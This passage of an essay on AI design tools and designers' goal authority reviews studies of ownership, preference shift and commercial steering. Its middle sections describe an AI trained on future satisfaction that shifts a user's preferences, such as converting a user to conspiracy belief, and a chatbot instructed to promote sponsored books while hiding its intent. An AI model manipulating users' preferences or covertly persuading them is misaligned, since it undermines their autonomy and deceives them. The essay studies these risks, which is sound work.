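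The writers disagreed about which contributions made a text theirs. Non-professionals tended to base ownership on ideas, while professionals put more weight on style and language. Several people based it on effort, including P14, who wanted to be able to say "I sweated it out". So two people could contribute the same amount to a story and differ about whether it was theirs. Designers may be similarly divided. For example, an illustrator might care most about her line, and a product designer about the concept.

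### Intent, style, process and outcome

A single ownership score hides these differences between parts of the work. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, asked separately about ownership of the idea, the style, the process and the finished piece. Their software, the Proactive Co-Creator, shows its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. If the user asks for a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends, the software might add a patio, mark it as its own guess, and ask questions with three to five suggested answers. The user can correct the guesses or tell the software to decide.

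Eight of the researchers' colleagues, five of them in AI research or engineering, used the AI tool for 30 minutes on whatever they liked, then rated its effects from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. Their sense of agency, defined as feeling in control of one's actions and their outcomes, averaged 4.25 for the process and 4.12 for both the idea and the finished piece. Style scored lowest, at about 3.9. One designer, P5, felt that using only words meant giving up most styling choices to the model.

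Ratings for ownership were lower, at 3.50 for the idea and 3.12 for the finished piece. Authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit, averaged 2.57 for style and between 2.71 and 2.86 for the other parts, so participants felt that the software had slightly reduced it. Half of the participants rated their ownership high and half rated it low, so hardly anyone was close to the overall ownership average of 3.22.

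Their reasons for low ownership had little in common. P5 thought she might have felt more ownership if she had arrived with an idea instead of exploring. P6 felt no ownership of any AI output. A logo in one of her images, for example, kept reminding her of the artists whose work had trained the model. P4 described choosing between options at every step, until by the end he didn't know "if this was what I wanted in the first place".

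All eight participants, including P4, rated the clarifying questions as giving them more agency than their usual tools, and P4 named them as the most useful feature. Yet he also suspected that a series of ready-made options had led him away from what he wanted. This was a small study of colleagues with no comparison group, but one such case is enough to show that a designer can feel more in control and still suspect that he has been led away from his goals.

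### The power to refuse

Designers who work with AI often describe choosing as a form of making. In *Protosampling* (Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026), five creative professionals each spent four hours with Atelier, a canvas for collecting reference pictures, generating images and video, and combining the results. One participant, P2, said, "It's my creative workspace and not the AI's workspace". P3 started from a famous film but felt ownership through seeing many variations side by side and "being able to accept and reject" them until a direction emerged.

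All five participants reported more agency with Atelier than with their current AI tools, and three reported more ownership. The largest gain was in how malleable the results felt. These ratings may be generous, because the participants were comparing four hours of guided use with their memories of other software, and the researchers had recruited them partly through direct contacts.

P1, a set designer, rated her sense of ownership one point higher with Atelier, but rated it one point lower for reflecting her intent. Differences this small may mean little, but she also said that the large number of images distracted her and made her wonder, "is this what I wanted? Or is this just exciting?" P5's preference seemed to change after seeing other versions. P5 said, "Now I am liking more this idea", but gave the same ownership rating as for other tools.

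The power to refuse can give a designer a strong feeling of control without much influence over the result. Suppose that 20 lamps are possible and she would be happy with 12 of them. The company that makes her software wants her to choose one of a particular four of those 12, perhaps because it sells the parts. If the software shows her all 20 in random order and she takes the first she is happy with, she will choose one of the company's four a third of the time, but if it shows her only those four, she will choose one of them every time.

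In both cases she can reject any lamp and never accepts one she dislikes, so she could honestly give her control the same high rating. Her power to refuse is real, unlike the control offered by the sliders in Carrera and colleagues' program, but it protects her only against lamps she would turn down. The company decides which of the acceptable lamps she gets. A model trained mostly on one kind of lamp could narrow her choice in the same way without any company intending it.

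The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could delete any suggestion. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, also linked their strong sense of ownership to feeling in control, which included not feeling nudged. They may have been right, but people who hadn't noticed an assistant nudging them would say the same.

Having a choice doesn't always make people feel in control, though. In Draxler and colleagues' study, participants who picked from three postcards felt no more in control than when they received just one. They couldn't ask for more postcards or change the words, whereas people using Atelier could do both for hours. The feeling of control may depend on being able to keep rejecting and adjusting suggestions. If so, it would be strongest in the tools that show designers the most AI suggestions.

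### Low ownership and unchanged goals

Feeling no ownership isn't a reliable sign that a goal has changed, either. P6's objection to the training data would apply even to an image that matched her original idea exactly. A professional writer may disown a story because the sentences aren't hers, even though she planned the plot. The four combinations are illustrated in the table with the example of the lamp designer.

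| | She feels the lamp is hers | She doesn't feel the lamp is hers |
|---|---|---|
| Her goal is the same | She models the lamp she had in mind | She describes the lamp in detail and the AI produces it exactly |
| Her goal has changed | She comes to prefer the AI's lamp and spends a week refining it | She comes to prefer the AI's lamp and still thinks of it as the AI's |

A sense of ownership may make it harder to notice that a goal has changed. People usually come to feel they own something by controlling it, knowing it well and investing themselves in it, and the designer does all three during her week of refining the lamp. The writers who adapted an assistant's arguments with their own memories did something similar. If someone then asked the designer where the idea came from, she might sincerely say it was hers.

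*Who Shaped What?* (2026) attempts to separate the human and AI contributions to an image. Even if software can do this, a log of contributions wouldn't settle whether a design is the designer's own. It would show that she drew the lampshade, for example, but not whether she had wanted a different lamp that morning.

### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Questionnaires are the right way to find out how people feel, and the feeling matters for its own sake. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that writing tools could trade authorship for efficiency if users routinely feel less attached to the text and less responsible for it. When researchers randomly assign people to different ways of working, as Chi and colleagues did, questionnaires can also show whether one way makes people feel less ownership than another.

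Ownership scores are hard to compare across studies. Draxler and colleagues used a single question about where a text should belong. Joshi and Vogel averaged ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. A designer could take full responsibility for a litter bin on a train without feeling any emotional connection to it, so her score would depend on which questions the researchers asked.

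People may also not distinguish between the feelings a questionnaire lists. Among Wang and Pushkarna's eight participants, ratings of agency and control were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). People who have just learned that an AI wrote their goals may also find it odd to claim them as their own, which could affect their answers.

The larger problem is that none of these questions records what the person wanted at the start. Wang and Pushkarna meant the intent ratings to capture whether software had preserved someone's original idea or steered them away from it. But the questions covered only how the software had affected the person's feelings of agency, ownership, control and authorship over their "creative intent, idea, or concept". Someone who had dropped their first idea for one the software suggested, and enjoyed the change, could truthfully have given high ratings.

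Researchers could measure both how much control designers feel and how much a tool influences them by randomly assigning designers to one of two versions of the same tool. One version would mostly suggest ornate lamps and the other plain ones, and designers could reject as many suggestions as they liked. If the two groups felt equally in control but produced different lamps, their sense of control would not have reflected the tool's influence. The before-and-after test from the bracket example would show whether the tool had changed only what they made or also what they wanted.

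## When a changed goal is still the designer's own

Suppose an experiment showed that designers who used the ornate version of a tool came to want ornate lamps. We couldn't tell from the size of the shift whether they had discovered something they like or lost some of their goal authority, meaning a person's standing and practical ability to set the aims of the work, revise them and refuse changes to them.

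### AI influence as ordinary discovery

Even before AI, designers revised their goals as they worked. A designer knows least about a project on its first day, so it would be odd to give her first idea special protection. Quist changed what Petra was trying to do with her school design, but hardly anyone would say the design was no longer hers.

AI can lead to the same kind of discovery. The designer who padded a headphone rest on an AI's advice did so to keep a rough edge from tearing the headband. Anyone can check that reason on a pair of headphones without trusting the software. A tool can also help before it suggests anything. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which writing prompts for an image generator led people to picture their vision and reflect on it, because the prompt needed more detail than they had worked out.

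Some people want a tool to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper on AI that can alter the preferences it serves, includes educational assistants and therapy chatbots among its examples of welcome influence. A novice who pays for design lessons would be disappointed if she still judged designs by the same criteria at the end of the course.

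### AI influence as a loss of authority

The opposing case is about how designers come to adopt AI suggestions, so it applies even if many of the suggestions are good. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, people tend to skip working out their goals, constraints and criteria for success before they turn to AI. A generic request still produces a fluent result, while an unusual goal takes effort to specify. A designer who asks for "a modern bedside lamp" will get something presentable, but she may never work out that she wanted a lamp for reading without waking anyone. If so, she has stopped using her authority to set the goal, even though nobody overruled her.

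An assistant doesn't have to be one-sided to influence people, either. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes living in the current one. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire that measured their value priorities. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending an action or promoting any value.

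Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than people who had only read, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction, and participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they moved. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

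The study had no human partners for comparison, so a conversation with a friend might have had the same effect. Its participants weren't designing anything. But if a designer consults a chatbot while defining the problem, even a temporary shift could end up in the brief. A popular chatbot could shift thousands of briefs in the same direction without anyone having argued for the change.

I don't expect either case to hold every time, because both can be true of one designer in the same week. The padding and the forgotten reading lamp differ in whether she has a reason for the new goal that she can check herself.

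### Tests of whether a new goal is hers

Four tests might help to determine whether a changed goal is still the designer's own: whether she is aware of the AI's influence, whether she endorses the new goal on reflection, whether she can reverse the change, and whether her goal would have changed without the AI. Each test gives the wrong answer in some cases if used alone.

A shopping experiment shows the problem with awareness. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so on average those books suited people no better than the rest. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people when the search page placed sponsored books near the top of its results, and by 61.2% when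 the chatbot was instructed to promote them.

Another group was warned before using the persuasive chatbot that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. Their figure was 55.5%, not significantly lower. People can therefore be swayed by an influence they know about, although some of them may have forgotten the warning by the time they chose. Being unaware of an influence isn't always a problem either. A designer who always pads headphone rests but has forgotten that an AI first suggested it hasn't lost anything that matters.

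Reversal can fail as a safeguard, even though it seems a stronger one. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured reversed within one task, but a designer who set her criteria before it reversed could be back to her usual priorities by the afternoon, with the client already working from the altered brief. Other changes are permanent and still her own, such as a change that comes from learning that rough edges tear headbands.

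The last test compares the designer's new goal with the one she would have reached without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI to their "natural evolution", which is how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The comparison shows whether the AI caused the change, but the AI's influence may be harmless. The designer of the headphone rest might never have thought of padding on her own, so under this test the criterion would not count as hers, even though it is sensible.

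A goal isn't necessarily the designer's own just because she would have adopted it without the AI. Suppose a lamp designer's software recommends chrome because a supplier pays for it, and the same supplier has paid a magazine that would have persuaded her to use chrome within the month. Her goal would have changed anyway, but a goal sponsored in both cases is hardly her own. Nobody can observe what an individual designer would have wanted without the AI, either. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before a recommender's release, the preference shifts it would cause and comparing them with shifts defined as safe, though someone still has to decide which shifts are safe.

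### Approval from a preference the software produced

Asking whether the designer endorses the changed goal seems the most respectful test, since it lets her decide whether the goal is her own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses a version of this test. Its instructions for classifying conversations exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks about the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents her values. They also exclude cases where the AI helped her articulate values she already held.

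The difficulty is that a designer can only reflect with the preferences she now has. If months of ornate suggestions have given her a taste for ornament, she will judge her new lamps by that taste and approve of them. Her approval would be equally sincere whether she had learned to see something good in ornament or had merely got used to it.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Whether Alice endorses the change therefore depends on when she is asked.

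The paper makes this precise by letting the person's scoring rule change over time. Let θₜ stand for her state of mind at step t, including her preferences, and let R with the subscript θₜ be the score that she then gives to what the AI does. A program that aims to please her at every moment maximises the total:

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + … , each score coming from her preferences at that step

The AI's actions can affect the next θ, so it can raise the total by changing the preferences used to score later steps. In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and his original preferences give the first one a score of −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he gives each later one +100. The total is 0 after two and +100 after three, so over three or more steps the AI gets the highest total by converting him.

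Training design software to maximise the number of suggestions that designers accept could create the same incentive. Shifting a designer's taste towards whatever the model draws most easily would raise the acceptance rate, even if nobody at the company intended it. This argument rests on simple invented cases, though, and doesn't show that any design tool behaves this way.

An AI that always served a person's first preferences would protect Bob, but it would also hold other people to poor ones. In the paper's therapy example, a chatbot trained on Charlie's initial preferences would encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed when he arrived, even if he was about to question them. In design, the same approach would keep Petra trying to fit her building to the contours of the slope.

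The mathematics can't show which change is an improvement, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. The numbers in Bob's conspiracy example also fit a student who gets harsh reviews of her drawings. She hates the first one (−100), learns to use criticism, and values every later one (+100). Most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

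The most cautious of their rules allows an AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the outcome to having no AI. In the bracket example, the designer at first accepted 10 extra grams for each point of looks, and later only 4. Suppose that without the software she would have made bracket B, and that a new bracket C weighs 295 grams and scores 9 for looks. The table gives the adjusted masses, where lower is better.

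| Bracket | By her earlier weights | By her later weights |
|---|---|---|
| B, which she would have made alone | 240 | 294 |
| A | 260 | 284 |
| C | 205 | 259 |

The rule allows the software to lead her to C, which beats B in both columns. It forbids leading her to A, which beats B only after she has come to care less about looks. If there were no C, the software would have to leave her alone. Padding on a headphone rest is probably like C, because the designer would have welcomed it at any stage once she knew about the headband. A change of taste is seldom like C, so the rule would forbid much of what people value in a teacher.

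### Whose authority is at stake

These tests all concern the designer's preferences, but she is rarely the only person with a say in the goal. Suppose a hotel commissions a lamp that its staff can repair. After a long session with an AI, the designer decides that a sealed lamp would be more beautiful. She might pass all four tests, but if she changes the goal without consulting the hotel, she overrides its authority over the lamp's purpose. She could have done this without AI, but a persuasive assistant makes it easier to arrive at a client meeting with a new goal and a convincing picture of it.

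In other cases, the employer may have the stronger claim to set the goal. The company that uses AdScoreAI can reasonably ask its designers to make adverts that attract clicks, so a designer whose taste gives way to that aim hasn't necessarily been wronged. But if the score stops tracking actual clicks and the staff keep trying to raise it, they are working towards a goal that nobody at the company chose.

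The people who will use a design often have a lot at stake and little power. A hotel guest can't attend the design review, but the designer still has no right to put him at risk of electric shock, even if she sincerely prefers a thinner cable. A program that resists this change limits her control to protect him, so more control for the designer isn't always better.

The software vendor's position is nearly the reverse of the guest's. It has great practical influence over what designers consider but usually no standing to set the aims of their projects. Designers may grant it some standing, for instance by buying a tool because they like its house style, but not simply by leaving a setting unchanged.

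### How a tool's owner could steer designers

A vendor can influence many designers at once through defaults. It chooses which materials appear first, what the safety factor starts at, and which criteria have sliders. The Fusion 360 studies found that designers often accept values they don't understand. If a lamp program has sliders for cost, brightness and style but none for ease of repair, designers may compare hundreds of lamps without thinking about repair, which would suit a vendor whose partners sell replacement lamps.

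Paid placement gives a toolmaker another customer, who wants a particular result. The clearest documented case in design software is BIMobject, though it doesn't involve AI persuasion. The company runs a library of digital building products, such as doors and windows, which architects can drop into their models. It says manufacturers use the platform to "reach, understand, and influence architects and designers" so that they specify those manufacturers' products. On its *how it works* page, BIMobject offers manufacturers a choice of plans, with advanced promotion in the top one, and lists among the benefits a higher chance of inclusion when designers adopt a product early in their models. In its *2025 survey report*, the company says 30% of 1,352 building professionals start their product searches on the platform, but this is a vendor's own figure and the respondents may be unusually keen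 on the platform.

General chatbots now carry advertising as well. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT at the start of 2026 (KESQ, *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT*, 2026), and by October they appeared on its free and low-cost tiers (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and then shows a sponsored placement. Designers often use ChatGPT to define a problem, so adverts could now appear when their goals are least settled, though this doesn't show that adverts have changed anyone's goals.

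Some AI design tools have defaults that favour suppliers. EP&T's *SnapEDA launches AI design partner* (2023) describes SnapMagic Copilot, an assistant for designing electronic circuits. When an engineer places a chip, the assistant suggests the manufacturer's recommended reference circuit. This is often what the engineer needs, since the manufacturer knows the chip. Nothing in the article indicates that anyone pays for the suggestion.

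Experiments show that much stronger steering is possible. In the e-book study, when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, which was above the 20% expected by chance but not significantly above the rate for the search page. The effect was large only when the researchers told the model to persuade. When they also told it to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of that group reported noticing any bias.

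Paid placement is the best-documented kind of influence, but it had a small effect in the experiment. The kind that had a large effect has no well-documented case in design software. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists "brand favoritism" among the dark patterns (designs that work against the user) that an assistant could use. Its example is a person who asks about the colour of light for sleep and gets unrequested product recommendations. The researchers wrote that exchange as a scenario for a user study, so it isn't evidence that a company does this.

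Even a small effect could matter to a supplier. If a placement raised the share of designers who chose a particular light fitting from 20% to 26.8%, 6,800 more designers out of 100,000 would choose it.

Choosing a sponsored product is different from acquiring a new goal. A reader who wanted a crime novel and got a sponsored one has kept her goal. Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider after learning which books were sponsored, and they could keep their book or take $1. The share who kept it fell by only about five points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, but only about a third of participants had kept their book in the first place. Offering a different book instead of $1 would have better tested whether persuasion had changed what people wanted to read.

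### A study that could measure goal shift

A direct study of designers would record their goals before they saw any software. Each designer would read a brief that left some priorities open, such as one for a bedside lamp, then name her main criterion and choose between pairs of lamps, as in the bracket test. The researchers would then randomly assign her to work with an AI, with a human partner, or alone. Everyone would answer equivalent questions afterwards and again, without help, some weeks later.

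Suppose that 40% of the designers working with AI change their main criterion, compared with 25% of those working alone. People change their minds without AI, so only the difference of 15 percentage points is attributable to having it. The researchers couldn't tell which 15 in every 100 designers changed their criterion because of the AI.

The 15 points are also a net figure. The AI might have led 20 designers in every 100 to change, while keeping 5 others on a criterion they would have dropped working alone. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 24 points. With only 50 in each, it would run from about −3 to 33, which is too wide to be much use. Many experiments with designers so far have had fewer than 50 per group.

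Comparing AI with a human partner would show whether AI affects designers' goals differently. If 38% of the designers who worked with a colleague also changed their criterion, AI would lead to about as many changes as ordinary conversation. But the changes could still differ in direction, which a count would miss. Some designers who talk to colleagues might move towards durability and others towards price or comfort, while most of those who work with AI move towards appearance.

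The later follow-up is necessary because experiments have found different durations for such effects. The shift in value priorities after a neutral chat had faded by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot trying to persuade people shifted their moral judgments, and the shift persisted for 14 days. A change in design goals could follow either pattern, or last longer because the designer has built something around the new goals.

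The same study could apply all four tests to the same people. The researchers would ask each designer where her new criterion came from, then show her the answers she gave at the start and ask which she now endorses. They would offer to restore her original design with no effort on her part. The group without AI would provide the comparison for the fourth test. Asking about endorsement again at the follow-up, after weeks without the tool, would make it a little less likely that she was judging by a taste she had just picked up from it.

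But recording the goals at the start could bias the result. A designer who has written "durability" on a form may stick to it, as Jakesch and colleagues feared their essay writers would, and the AI would then look less influential than it is in ordinary work. Asking could also have the opposite effect, since Rahman and colleagues note that asking people about their values can change them. They used three matched sets of questions so that nobody answered the same one twice, and they didn't reveal until the end that the study measured changes in values.

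As a further precaution, the researchers could let a random half of each group skip the first questionnaire. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so their final criteria could be compared without the earlier answers. Among designers who skipped it, if 50% of those with AI ended up putting appearance first, compared with 30% of those who worked alone, the AI would be the likely cause. If the gap was only 10 points among designers who had stated their goals first, stating them had probably held some of the goals in place. The questionnaire would then have distorted the measurement, but designers might be able to keep their goals steadier by stating them before they start.

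### Benchmarks for changing intentions

Computer scientists have recently built tests of how well AI handles users who change their minds, but these don't measure whether the new goal is still the user's own. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, define intent drift as a failure in which outdated parts of a request continue to affect an AI's answer. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. An AI passes if it solves the final version.

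All eight models in the main test did worse when the requirements changed during the conversation than when they got the final request directly. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it got the final request directly, and 18.4% after the hardest conversations. Length alone doesn't explain a drop like this, since one model averaged 0.734 in equally long conversations without changes and 0.469 when the requirements changed.

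This bears on goal authority, because a designer who can't get her software to drop an old requirement has lost some practical ability to revise her goal. But the benchmark can't detect an AI that changes people's goals, because the researchers fix the user's final intention before the conversation begins.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, come closer with Drift-Bench++, where an AI's question can prompt a simulated shopper or airline customer to reconsider. The chance that a relevant question does so ranges from 10% for an "avoidant" customer to 80% for a "dependent" one. The program then picks the new intention at random from the valid alternatives on that topic, to prevent the AI from steering the customer towards one of them. Changes triggered by questions also count towards a fixed maximum, which asking more questions can't raise.

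These are sensible choices for a fair test of whether an AI can keep up, but they remove the AI's influence on what users want, which is what matters here. In real use, an AI that talked a designer out of a repairable lamp and then drew a perfect sealed one would have followed her current intention exactly. The researchers also analysed 16,596 real sessions with a commercial AI agent and found each of their four kinds of change in what users wanted, from a small refinement to a completely different task. These records have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the changes the agent caused. Letting the AI steer the simulated customers wouldn't help much, because the researchers choose how suggestible those customers are. Measuring how suggestible people are requires human participants.

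### What to preserve between a sketch and a model

Researchers have started to introduce measures of whether software keeps a designer's intentions in a narrower task, turning a rough sketch into CAD. *From XR Sketches to CAD* (Qi, 2026) considers designers who wear a headset and draw in the air, which is imprecise. Its example is a chair with a wobbly rail, one leg that is too short, curved armrests and a sparse backrest. The wobble and the short leg are mistakes, the curve is deliberate, and the designer hasn't yet decided on the backrest.

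Software that tidied everything would correctly straighten the rail and even up the legs, but it would also wrongly flatten the armrests and complete the backrest. The result might still closely match the sketch by a standard measure of shape. Completing the backrest is the subtler error, because it settles a question the designer had left open rather than contradicting a decision she had made.

Qi proposes three measures:

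- Intent preservation is how often the software keeps intended features and corrects known errors. It also covers unintended changes to chosen features and any open parts that the software completes without approval.
- Constraint recovery is whether the CAD model captures the relationships the designer meant. If the legs should match, they should stay equal when she changes the height of the chair.
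- Correction effort is the work of repairing unwanted changes, including the time spent answering the software's questions. It excludes the work of developing the design further.

Nobody has yet tested these measures, and they depend on knowing what the designer originally intended. A designer who sees a handsome flat backrest may sincerely say she had always pictured one. Qi therefore wants research data to mark original intentions separately from later decisions, because the finished model doesn't show which is which.

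A design partner shouldn't aim for perfect preservation, though. An assistant could score very well by never changing an open part without permission and never suggesting anything, but the designer would be left with an unfinished chair. Qi suggests offering several backrests that fit the rest of the sketch and letting the designer choose. She might then pick slats she would never have thought of, and the backrest would be on record as open when she picked them.

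## Ways of working that keep the goal with the designer

Software that offers several backrests, as Qi suggests, can contribute to a design without deciding an open question for the designer. Other measures apply before the software generates anything, while it makes suggestions, when the designer chooses among the results, or after she finishes. Most change the tool or the order of work, because general warnings about AI influence had little effect in the writing experiments.

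### Before generation: stating the goal

A designer who states her aims before she opens an AI tool should be less influenced by its early suggestions. The experiment on health arguments couldn't test this because the researchers assigned the aims, but people who wrote down their own ideas first felt more autonomy and ownership.

People are likely to leave things out when they first state their goals. In the first of the two studies in *ToMigo*, participants wrote a short design brief, uploaded four to six reference pictures, and then listed at least four features they wanted, all before seeing any AI output. They had stated 49% of these features in the brief and implied another 35%. The other 16% contradicted the brief, were unrelated to it, or followed from it only weakly.

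Some of those features may have come from the pictures, but participants clearly had not described everything they wanted at the first attempt. If a designer's brief is also incomplete, a later comparison with it will make some of her original wishes look like changes. She can reduce this problem by rereading the brief and adding to it before she opens the tool.

Stating aims early also has a drawback. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, warns that people who structure a request too soon lose some of the openness that makes exploration useful. His paper is purely conceptual, but his concern fits the earlier finding that designers using parametric CAD changed their goals less often than those who modelled shapes directly. A written goal should therefore be easy to revise.

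### Before generation: making intentions editable

For *DesignerlyLoop* (2025), Wang, Tong and colleagues first interviewed eight designers about their work with chatbots. One complained about trying to change an assumption midway: "I either accept the whole reasoning chain or start over". Another spent 12 minutes of a half-hour session reminding the chatbot of background such as accessibility requirements and the budget.

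Their software, also called DesignerlyLoop, has two canvases. The first contains boxes for the designer's goals, constraints and strategies, which she can rewrite, delete or reconnect. Double-clicking a box opens the second canvas, where the AI shows its reasoning on that topic as a chain of steps. She can change one step without discarding the rest. The software uses the boxes she has linked as context for what it generates next. This addresses two routes of influence, because the AI is less likely to fill in aims she hasn't stated and she can see where its reasoning differs from hers.

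Wang and colleagues tested DesignerlyLoop with 20 designers, whom they call professionals but later say were not all professionals. Each designer worked on one problem, such as how to improve waiting in public spaces, for 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a comparison program. Half used DesignerlyLoop first. The comparison program had the same AI model and a similar diagram canvas, but no editable reasoning.

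DesignerlyLoop scored 77.6 out of 100 for usability, against 69 for the comparison program. Designers also rated it significantly higher for control, transparency and trust. Experts judged the designs made with it more useful and better overall, but the paper reports a significant gain in novelty only from the designers' own ratings. Each designer worked on the same problem with both programs, so they already had a solution in mind in the second session. Alternating which program came first spread this advantage across both, but repeating the problem makes the study weak evidence of how people form a goal from scratch.

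The extra structure takes effort. One participant, P8, thought the branching suited early ideas better than work that had to converge quickly. The paper is inconsistent about mental load. It attributes the better designs partly to the load of a complex interface, but elsewhere says the tool didn't increase mental load.

### Whether a tool for forming intent also shapes it

DesignerlyLoop drafts the first boxes itself. In an invented walkthrough, a designer called Lin describes a storytelling app for children aged five to eight, and the software divides it into five topics: story background, onboarding, layout, navigation and personalisation. Lin notices that the list has nothing on using several senses, and adds it. A designer who missed the gap could have edited the tidy plan but would have seen no reason to. The Fusion 360 studies found a similar problem with default values, which designers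 could change but often left alone.

ToMigo also writes a first draft. It reads the brief and reference pictures, infers design decisions such as the mood, colours and art style, and puts each on a card that the user can edit, delete or lock. It asks clarifying questions too. In the second study, the researchers recruited 32 people and excluded one for giving contradictory answers. Each participant spent up to 15 minutes on a design they chose beforehand, using either ToMigo or a chat window connected to GPT-4.1.

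People with ToMigo gave significantly higher ratings for help working out how to generate the best possible design (3.88 on average, against 3.07). The other scales, including the one on developing intentions, showed no significant difference. With about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The interviews suggest that ToMigo both clarified people's aims and added to them. P15 already knew how the poster should look and used the cards to settle details. P6, who knew little about design, said that without a card for art style, "I might not have thought about that aspect". P6 was glad to have this criterion, but it came from a list the researchers had made by asking people what they wanted in a birthday invitation. That list may leave out something that a safety notice needs.

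Starting with empty cards would reduce the software's influence, but it would also remove much of its help. One participant, P15, said a blank card labelled "composition" would not have led to ideas such as a layered composition. Other participants found the number of cards overwhelming, and P12 found it easier to tell the chat what to change.

In the study's clearest goal shift, P9 gave up the idea of a beach bar after seeing the AI's version. P9 was using the plain chat, without the cards, but a single case can't show that the cards would have prevented the shift.

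### During the work: suggestions on request

The editor tested in *Who Owns the Text?* (January 2026) offered a suggestion only when the writer clicked a button, which should keep suggestions from interrupting her thoughts. Each suggestion was one sentence at most, which should limit how much the AI decides at once. Suggested text stayed grey until the writer accepted it.

The 176 participants each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, psychological ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Mental effort was about 0.9 points lower for both.

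These drops may be partly due to the different kinds of writing. The study also can't show whether it helps to have writers request suggestions and to keep those suggestions short, because every AI task did both. It does show that these measures don't eliminate the loss of ownership. They also didn't obviously reduce the AI's share of the text, which was 28% to 31%. The share was similar in the social media experiment, where suggestions appeared without being requested, though the tasks and models were different.

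The researchers did vary one feature of the software. Half of the participants gave it a sample of their writing, and it imitated their style. These participants' ownership scores were about 0.43 points higher than the others', which made up for less than half of the loss in ownership. Draxler and colleagues had detected no such benefit in a much smaller study.

People who got personalised suggestions also took a larger share of their text from the AI, by about five percentage points. They may have accepted more because the sentences expressed what they meant, or because familiar phrasing made unfamiliar ideas harder to notice. The second possibility is a reason for caution for anyone trying to keep her own aims. An image generator that imitates a designer's drawing style could similarly make a new direction look like her own.

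Another drawback of giving suggestions only on request is that a designer who has never thought of padding a headphone rest is unlikely to ask about it. If she asked for general comments at set points, such as after each prototype, the AI might suggest padding without constantly interrupting her.

### During the work: changing who leads

Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026), in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, argue that an AI partner should lead while the designer is exploring, by making extreme suggestions that widen her range of ideas, and follow her plan once she knows what she wants. This would address both fixation on early ideas and unwanted changes during later work.

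Their position paper relies partly on a 2024 study of collaborative gameplay by Lobo and colleagues. According to the paper's summary of that study, people found AI agents that followed the human's plan warmer and more competent. They found agents that took the lead less warm, but valued their efficiency and determination. These impressions of a game partner don't show whether either kind of agent changed what people wanted.

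The rule also lets the AI lead most when the designer's aims are least settled. In the essay experiments, the difference between people with opposing assistants already appeared in the first sentence. It would be safer for the designer to write down her own directions before the AI starts to lead, then ask it for ideas that differ from them.

Peng and colleagues want the AI to decide when to lead. If it doesn't recognize that a designer has settled on a lamp, it will keep proposing new ones. A manual switch would avoid this mistake, but the designer would have to remember to use it.

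Weiss distinguishes an AI's initiative from its autonomy, which is how independently it works on a task. A program that spends all night drawing a specified lamp from 50 angles has a lot of autonomy but doesn't need to propose anything new. One that asks whether the lamp should be dimmable takes initiative, even if it needs permission to draw each line. The question is more likely than the drawings to change the designer's goal, so limiting autonomy alone won't protect that goal.

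Weiss describes four ways of working with AI and when to move between them. Under Instruction, the person directs the AI closely while she works out what she knows and wants. Once she understands a self-contained task well enough, she can hand it to the AI under Delegation, but she should still review at least a sample of the results. Assistance suits routine parts of skilled work, and Co-creation suits tasks that need several perspectives. Weiss assumes the person is an expert who can judge the results, so his rules don't directly apply to novices.

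### At selection: several proposals

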